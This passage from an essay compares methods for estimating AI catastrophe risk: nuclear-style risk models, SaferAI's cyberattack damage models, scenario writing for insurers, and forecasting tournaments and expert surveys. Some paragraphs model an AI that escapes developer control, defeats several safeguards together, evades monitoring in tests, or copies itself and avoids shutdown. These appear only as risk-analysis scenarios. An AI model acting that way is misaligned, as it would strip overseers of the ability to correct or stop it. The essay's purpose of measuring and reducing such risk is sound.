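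The model doesn't specify when to make that change. Cosmos Institute's objection to P(doom) also applies to step 3, since nothing in the six steps connects laboratory findings to a probability. To make that connection, each step would need its own model, with measurable inputs and an agreed rule for converting the measurements into a probability.

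## The view that engineering risk models can be extended to AI

In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers needed the probability of a kind of disaster that had never happened at a large commercial reactor. They estimated it by studying failures of pumps, valves and pipes, which were common enough to count. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them. Carlsmith does something similar with his premises, but engineers keep dividing the steps until they reach events they can measure. Several groups of researchers now want to apply the engineers' method to AI.

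### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators had long assumed that a reactor's physical barriers would prevent any release of radioactive material, even in the worst accident. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an essay by the non-profit organisation SaferAI, recounts that experts recognised in 1966 that a melting core in a large reactor could break through them. Regulators now had to argue that meltdowns were possible but very unlikely, so they needed an estimate of the probability. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen took on the task, though one adviser had wondered at the start, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The team gave its estimate in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

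The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards to its possible causes. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the failure, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce it alone.

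In an invented example, a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if the emergency cooling then fails. The emergency cooling fails if its power supply fails or if both of its pumps fail. Tests put the chance of a power failure at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of each pump failing at 1 in 50. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail 1 time in 2,500, and the emergency cooling as a whole will fail about 0.14% of the time. Engineers can then estimate that a meltdown of this kind should happen about once in 700,000 reactor-years, even if nobody has ever seen one.

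The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose the same technician services both pumps and tends to make the same mistake on each, so that when one pump fails, the other fails half the time. The data on single pumps are unchanged, but both pumps now fail 1 time in 100, and the meltdown comes about once in 91,000 reactor-years, nearly eight times as often as before.

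In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the basic method. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its support for the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling. The study had found that apparently minor faults like these contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on. That finding was useful even though the probabilities were in dispute.

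Later experience also gives a rough test of the study's probabilities. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reactors around the world have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so if that figure applied everywhere, we would expect about one core melt. There have been severe core melts at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and in three reactors at Fukushima. A single tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima, so it makes sense to count those three as one accident. That makes three accidents in total, and if the study's figure were right for all reactors, the chance of at least three would be about 8%.

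The estimate was therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five. The comparison is crude, because Rasmussen's team had analysed two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. In the United States alone, one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years fits the estimate reasonably well. An error of this size is small for an event that nobody had seen, but Lewis was still right that the uncertainty was larger than the study had stated. If people could estimate extinction-level AI risk to within a factor of five, most of the present disagreement would disappear.

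### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adapts the nuclear approach to AI. A companion study by an overlapping team, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks by people who use AI.

The researchers begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They modelled nine, ranging from an amateur who sends fraudulent emails to a state's best hackers stealing secrets. For each one they calculate

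annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to get through several steps, so the chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

The next step is to estimate the damage without AI. In one scenario, small criminal gangs hold the data of small companies to ransom. Using industry surveys, crime reports and advice from a specialist, the team assumed that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million a year. To check these figures, the team scaled the model up to all the gangs in the business. This gave about $600 million a year in ransom payments, compared with the $813 million that the company Chainalysis had reported worldwide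 for 2024.

To bring in AI, the team used two standard tests, Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if a gang had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and answered again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the ransom scenario alone, so the team had a language model play five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

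The last step is a simulation in which a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible annual damages.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. It appeared to lower the damage from ransom attacks on large companies and from espionage by elite state hackers. The reason given in the simulated experts' answers was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall came from the method, because the language model's ranges tended to be narrower than those the team had used for the baseline, which removed some of the largest losses from the average.

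The table shows the simulated experts' figures for ransom attacks on small companies. "Perfect scores" refers to an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks, and 5% of the simulations fall below the range and 5% above it.

| Estimate | AI used | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | Late 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| | Perfect scores | 5 | 18 | 64 |
| Attempts per gang per year | Late 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
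| | Perfect scores | 72 | 250 | 712 |
| Annual damage | Late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| | Perfect scores | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With late-2025 AI, the high figure for damage is about 200 times the low one. The simulation's most likely figure is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but the two aren't comparable. The baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas the simulation has a long tail of very expensive outcomes that raises its average well above its most likely figure.

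Human experts who estimated the same scenario expected AI to increase the damage much more, in some cases by over ten times as much. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

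These are wide ranges for one kind of crime, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They also assume that defenders won't improve their defences, although defenders can use AI too. But unlike P(doom), the models can be checked, because cybercrime happens every year. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers will know something is wrong with it. SaferAI had not yet tested its models against real incidents when it published the essay.

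### Whether smaller questions give better answers

A reader of the essay doubted that such a detailed model was worth having and suggested describing the new AI to experts and asking them how much damage it would do in a year. The reader argued that a model of a nuclear plant provides most of what we learn about its risk, whereas multiplying attackers by attempts teaches us very little. The reader added that this calculation may also omit the most important effects. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will attempt them, and if losses become painful, companies will spend more on defence. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for both.

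SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and reach a consensus on them more easily, and that a standard textbook on the subject cites evidence that dividing a question improves the answers. The reader thought easier consensus was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because experts who agree about every part and still disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts asked only about the total may be imagining different scenarios. It hopes to try both methods and compare them.

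The reader's objection matters because people who accept SaferAI's inputs fully share a probability only if they also accept the formula. Otherwise, they get the same output only because a computer does the multiplication. For ransom attacks, a few years of data could show whether the narrow questions or the broad one predicted losses better. No such test would be possible for extinction, so a critic could reject the formula indefinitely.

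### Risk bands and Bayesian networks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two other attempts to adapt engineering methods. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors start from the AI system, whereas SaferAI starts from an attacker. They systematically examine the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from the harms to the system. This should catch dangers that a list of familiar scenarios would miss, although Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

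Wisakanto's team asks assessors for broad bands instead of precise probabilities. The basic formula is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose a capability certainly exists, the chance that somebody misuses it in a given year is 1 in 100, and the chance that the misuse causes the harm is 1 in 50. The chance of harm that year is then 1 in 5,000, which an assessor might report as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". Another assessor whose estimate was anywhere from half to five times as high could report the same band. The assessors also write down their assumptions, so a reader can see why they chose that band.

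Bands make agreement easier, and for extinction-level AI risk even a band covering a factor of ten would be a great improvement. But assessors still need a way to choose the right band. The formula also suits misuse by people better than loss of control. If the danger is an AI that pursues its own goals, the middle term becomes the chance that it uses a capability against us, which we can't estimate from records of human crime.

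Jackson, Raman and colleagues have proposed using Bayesian networks to decide when the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows showing which factors influence others, and a table of probabilities for each factor. Someone who learns one fact, such as a new test result, can then update the probabilities of everything that depends on it. If the probability of serious harm passed an agreed limit, a developer might have to pause a release or undergo an audit. American aviation rules already set such a limit. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

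The arrows matter because the steps of an AI attack tend to become easier together. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and there is a 50% chance that the AI is good enough to help. If it is, each step has an 80% chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 20% chance. Someone who looks at the steps separately will give each a 50% chance and calculate a chance of about 0.1% for the whole attack. The correct answer is about 5.4%, because all ten steps depend on the same AI. SaferAI's models partly account for this dependence by linking each step to a benchmark score.

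In a Bayesian network, a factor that depends on ten yes-or-no questions needs a table with 1,024 rows, and experts would have to fill in most of them by judgement. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

### What 22 experts found missing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They didn't agree on what kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which the experts thought was rarely justified. Correcting this takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that could be related grows quickly, from 10 in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten.

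The data are poor even for cyberattacks. Benchmarks show what an AI can do, but little about how often people will use it to cause harm. Victims often keep attacks secret, and incident reports rarely record whether AI helped. As more attackers adopt AI, it will also become harder to know how much damage they would have done without it.

Validation is the most serious gap. Engineers normally test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but AI risk models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. The workshop's participants suggested checking one part of a model at a time. For example, researchers can give novices access to an AI, measure how much better they do at a hacking task and compare the result with the improvement assumed in the model. Modellers can also vary each input to see which ones affect the answer. This helps show where better data would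 be most valuable, but a model can be wrong even if its answer barely changes when the inputs do.

Participants expected the field to need many models, and this didn't worry them much. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs. Where the figures themselves matter, Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can give more weight to the models with the best track records. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so the choice of weights would be another judgement that people could dispute.

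Someone also has to build the models and keep them up to date. Participants thought that an organisation that sells services to an AI developer should not audit that developer's risk model. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it, and a way to share sensitive details only with trusted bodies. Developers have commercial reasons to present their risks as small, so a body that combined everyone's results would need protection from that pressure.

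The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls on the companies that sign it to model the most serious risks, including loss of control, using "state of the art" methods. But it doesn't define "state of the art", and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. Two companies could therefore model loss of control in good faith, use quite different methods, and report figures that nobody can compare.

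The workshop concentrated on catastrophic misuse, particularly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covered only parts of the loss-of-control problem. Modellers of cyberattacks can take the steps in their models from a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Loss of control has no such catalogue, and no past cases from which to work out which steps to include. SaferAI plans to model loss of control eventually, but says it is taking a "very different approach that is more qualitative in nature".

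### Catastrophes nobody has listed

All of these methods begin with a list of things that could go wrong. If the list is incomplete, the total will usually be too low, even if every probability on it is correct. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty with AI. Doctors who test a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is. With advanced AI, there may be possible disasters that no one has thought of. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

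Carpenter and colleagues' remedy is to have one group write detailed stories about catastrophes and another group, with experience in insurance, estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. American insurers already do part of this. A US government programme has asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, although no such attack has ever happened. Carpenter and colleagues would repeat the exercise for AI, keeping the two groups independent and publishing the stories and estimates after each round.

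They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those known to God alone. Each story moves an event from the last group into the middle one. They then compare an analyst who uses the stories with one who relies on history and notices an imagined danger only with probability π. If the danger strikes λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the second analyst's estimate of annual losses is wrong by an average of

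$$-(1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

Suppose a disaster would happen once in 200 years and cost $400 billion, an average of $2 billion a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing it will underestimate annual losses by $1.4 billion on average. These errors add up across all the imagined dangers. They shrink if analysts get better at noticing dangers on their own, so the stories help most at the beginning.

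The mathematics is correct but proves less than it may seem to, because it measures error against the underwriters' own estimates and assumes that any errors in those estimates cancel out. If underwriters consistently exaggerate a frightening story, an analyst who ignores it could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues discuss what would happen if anxious writers and underwriters inflated the risk in this way. Both analysts' estimates also omit events that nobody has imagined, and no number of stories can show how many of those remain.

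The detail in the stories creates another problem. The chance of a bomb on that exact corner at that exact hour is practically zero, but a government needs the total chance of all such bombs in all cities, so somebody has to decide how many similar events each story represents. This is the reference class problem again, although a good story at least makes clear what people are estimating.

Extinction fits this framework badly. Underwriters learn to estimate risk from the claims they receive, and they could never receive one for human extinction. The formula also adds up losses from events that can happen repeatedly. Replacing it with the probability that an event happens at least once would be easy, but the underwriters would still have to supply the rate.

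### From misuse to extinction

Entering larger losses into a working model of ransom attacks would not make it a model of extinction. Asteroid researchers can extrapolate from small impacts to enormous ones because the same process produces both. Criminal gangs want money, and they need living victims to pay it. Even the $2.9 billion at the top of SaferAI's range doesn't indicate how often an attack would kill everyone, because the attackers would need different aims and would face different obstacles. Murray and colleagues say that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly and that wholly new kinds of attack would need another approach.

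An AI that resisted control would also undermine the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in a million. But an AI clever enough to defeat one safeguard may well defeat the others. If, after beating the first, it has a 50% chance of beating each of the other two, all three fail 1 time in 400, which is 2,500 times as often. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal the difference.

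Modelling is still possible, because human hackers also look for weak points and SaferAI allows for this by asking about each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the previous one. Security experts have watched thousands of people break into computers, but they lack similar evidence about AI agents. Researchers could begin to collect it, for example by measuring how often agents evade monitoring in tests and how quickly staff notice and stop them. Such tests are imperfect, but modellers could use the results in place of some of their guesses.

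Measurements would probably cover only the earlier steps toward a catastrophe. Two people might accept a model in which, about once in 100 years, an AI escapes its developer's control and survives the first attempts to shut it down. If one thinks that 1 in 10 such escapes would lead to extinction or permanent loss of control, that person's estimate of the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. If the other thinks the figure is 1 in 100,000, because people would have many more chances to recover, the estimate is 1 in 10 million a year. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 even though they share most of a model. If better monitoring halved the number of escapes, both would agree that it had halved the risk, but the second might think the remaining danger too small to justify the cost.

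## The view that pooled expert judgement can stand in for a model

Engineering models of AI risk already rely on expert judgement where data are lacking. Some forecasting researchers would ask experts directly for the probability of catastrophe. They hope that a group of careful people, with incentives to be accurate and time to argue, can partly substitute for a model until somebody builds one.

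### Why state a number at all

Molly Hickman, who has worked for the Forecasting Research Institute and the prediction platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make forecasts about AI whether or not they use numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, but a vague one. When 23 NATO officers translated such phrases into probabilities, their answers varied widely.

Numbers also let us see how opinions change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of human extinction this way, but Hickman thinks we can still hold forecasters to account on nearer questions. If AI progress keeps surprising someone, we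 have reason to doubt their view of where AI is heading.

Hickman gives an example of two people, one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The other person gives it an 80% chance and would go up to only 10.2%, because they already expected something like it.

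The sceptic's figures are inconsistent, however. Someone who sees a 1% chance of coming to believe the risk is one in a thousand should already put it at one in 100,000 or more, which is at least ten times the sceptic's stated risk. This error somewhat supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk negligible. But the sceptic can fix it by giving the attack a lower probability, and the two people will then disagree as much as before.

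### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts would agree if they had the time and the incentive. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk, and the others were superforecasters. Participants wrote out their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and also predicted others' forecasts well.

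The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Individual answers varied far more. A commenter who analyzed the data found that the middle 90% of extinction estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

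Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during four months of argument. Some blamed the format. One, in a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Recruitment may also have widened the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern.

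How organisers ask the question can also affect the answers. In a separate survey of the public, people gave a risk of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in…") than in percentages. An employee of the institute expected the tournament's participants to be less suggestible, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

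Part of the disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would arrive. When the superforecasters assumed it would come by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100.

### Predicting other people's predictions

An organiser can't reward people for being right about 2100. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which the organiser divides forecasters into two independent groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions nobody can settle in time.

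They explain the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The forecasters win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on the same number, none of them gains by changing it alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too and arriving at the same 500 million.

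Reciprocal scoring has done well where researchers could test it. In a randomised experiment, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a third group with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, and Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight.

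Gillies used "intersubjective" for a probability that a group shares, but under reciprocal scoring, someone is intersubjectively accurate if they can predict what others will say. They can do this without sharing the others' beliefs, just as an atheist who knows a church well can predict what its members believe about the afterlife.

The story of Anna, Bob and Charlie also assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. That is reasonable for many questions, but careful people's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. If a superforecaster's own research suggests 0.1% but she expects the other group to settle on 3%, she will earn the most by submitting 3%. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong track records have no reason to expect bias from one another. But even if she thinks the others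 are unbiased, she still has an incentive to submit 3% as long as she expects them to disagree with her.

Even professionals can confuse a prediction about a panel with a belief about the world. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a later project of the institute that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Their report originally gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. The survey had in fact asked what share of the panel would choose the word "rapid" in 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why this matters. Imagine someone who really does think rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to announce it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. That person should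 give a 36% chance that the panel will announce rapid progress:

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$$

The institute corrected the wording, but we still can't tell which question the respondents thought they were answering.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend such measures as a supplement to ordinary scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, and argue that they would save many lives even if they improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. That is a good reason to use them for pandemics, but a much weaker reason to trust them about 2100.

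In the tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgement generally, and there is some evidence that people who predict others' views well are also good at short-range forecasting. But they may also have just assumed that others thought as they did, as people often do. If most participants gave low figures, anyone who gave a low figure and made that assumption would score well.

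### Why nobody budged, and who was right so far

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the deadlock puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians. They suggest that people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely about the distant future because they would not face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long term.

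The overestimates look like a bias, but the extreme long-range forecasts are harder to interpret. According to the threshold theory, the danger comes only once people can no longer check AI, and an unbiased person who believes this would make the same pattern of forecasts.

By late 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

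| What AI achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same general progress produced all four, so the fair ratio is much smaller. The results are also evidence only about how fast AI improves, so a person can accept that the experts were right about mathematics and still think humanity will keep control.

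However, the experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about the price of green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon from the air. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk. So trusting the better forecasters would not settle the dispute.

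The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. However, the organisers found no sign that it beat a simple rule of extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such a rule, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a crowd will outperform even a crude model.

Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on AI progress since then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups on the later panel give an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Over nine months, the superforecasters also moved towards the experts on how much AI will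 change society by 2040. We would expect this from Bayes's rule, since both groups were watching the same AI systems improve. But the arrival of powerful AI is only the first step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

### Looking for the cause of the disagreement

The institute went back to that argument in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't just a misunderstanding.

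| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

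The concerned group lowered its estimates slightly, though the sceptics were not the main reason. Three of the six people who lowered theirs said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This leaves out much of what people mean by permanent loss of control. For example, it would not cover a future in which machines ran a booming economy and kept ten million humans alive but powerless.

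The participants looked for short-term questions, mostly ones that would be answered by 2030, whose answers should change somebody's mind. For each question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and how likely they would think a catastrophe was after either answer. One of the best questions was whether evaluators such as METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic's forecast and a typical concerned participant's from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

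A question can score low on the researchers' scale and still be important. If a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain piece of good news has a one in five chance of arriving, the news would cut their estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. Most people would call whether the news arrives an important question, but on the researchers' scale it is only 5–10% as informative as hearing from an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen.

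The concerned experts would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned experts started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff tried to weigh these rival reference classes, but events up to 2030 will not settle which one to use.

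The table suggests that the two groups are closer than their figures for 2100 imply. They nearly agree about the chance of something terrible over a thousand years, and disagree mostly about when it would happen and whether it would cause human extinction. This is progress in understanding the dispute, but it doesn't provide a common figure for extinction this century.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. One person could sensibly infer this, but if everyone relies on everyone else, the group can change its mind without anybody having looked at the evidence.

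### What larger surveys add

The tournament and the collaboration involved few AI experts. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

The median and mean differ because a minority gave very high figures. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. The group as a whole holds neither view, and surveying more people would only measure the spread more precisely.

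Selecting people with similar backgrounds doesn't remove the disagreement. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. Their median probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, but their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Critics complained that most of those invited came from one circle and had received influential memos to read beforehand. The organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

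Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. The 111 respondents fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and another that sees it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although the concept is central to the case for catastrophe. The respondents who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas.

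Some sceptics might worry more if they read more about AI safety, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. The superforecasters in the 2023 collaboration spent weeks on the arguments and remained unpersuaded.

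A Delphi study is designed to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. They thought cost-effective precautions would lower that to about 12%.

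These numbers sound far more alarming than the tournament's, but "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or some comparable harm to society. The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel considered a much worse outcome, in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of this at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

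| Who answered | Event | By | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | median 25%, mean 34% |
| Panel of AI experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Delphi experts | Dangerous capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | mean 21.5% |

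Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the 24 risks. If each risk had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71%, but a single event could fall under several headings. Combining the risks properly would require a causal model of how one leads to another.

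### When 241 language models agree

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 survey's question to 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed much more closely than the human researchers, whose answers had a standard deviation five times as large. Newer models agreed even more closely, and 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

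The models' agreement isn't enough to make this the best estimate available. Kauk thinks their estimates probably reflect what people have written, including the published surveys, as modified by the developers' training. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. More reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the ranges around them, mostly by raising the upper end.

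Pooling works because independent errors tend to cancel out. If every pair of respondents has errors with a correlation of ρ, then *n* respondents are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the 241 models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their answers provide about as much information as those of two independent respondents. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent is fewer than ten. Nobody can measure the correlation for extinction, because that would require knowing the errors, but it is unlikely to be low among models that learned from much of the same text. Human experts who read the same essays and attend the same meetings have a milder version of this problem.

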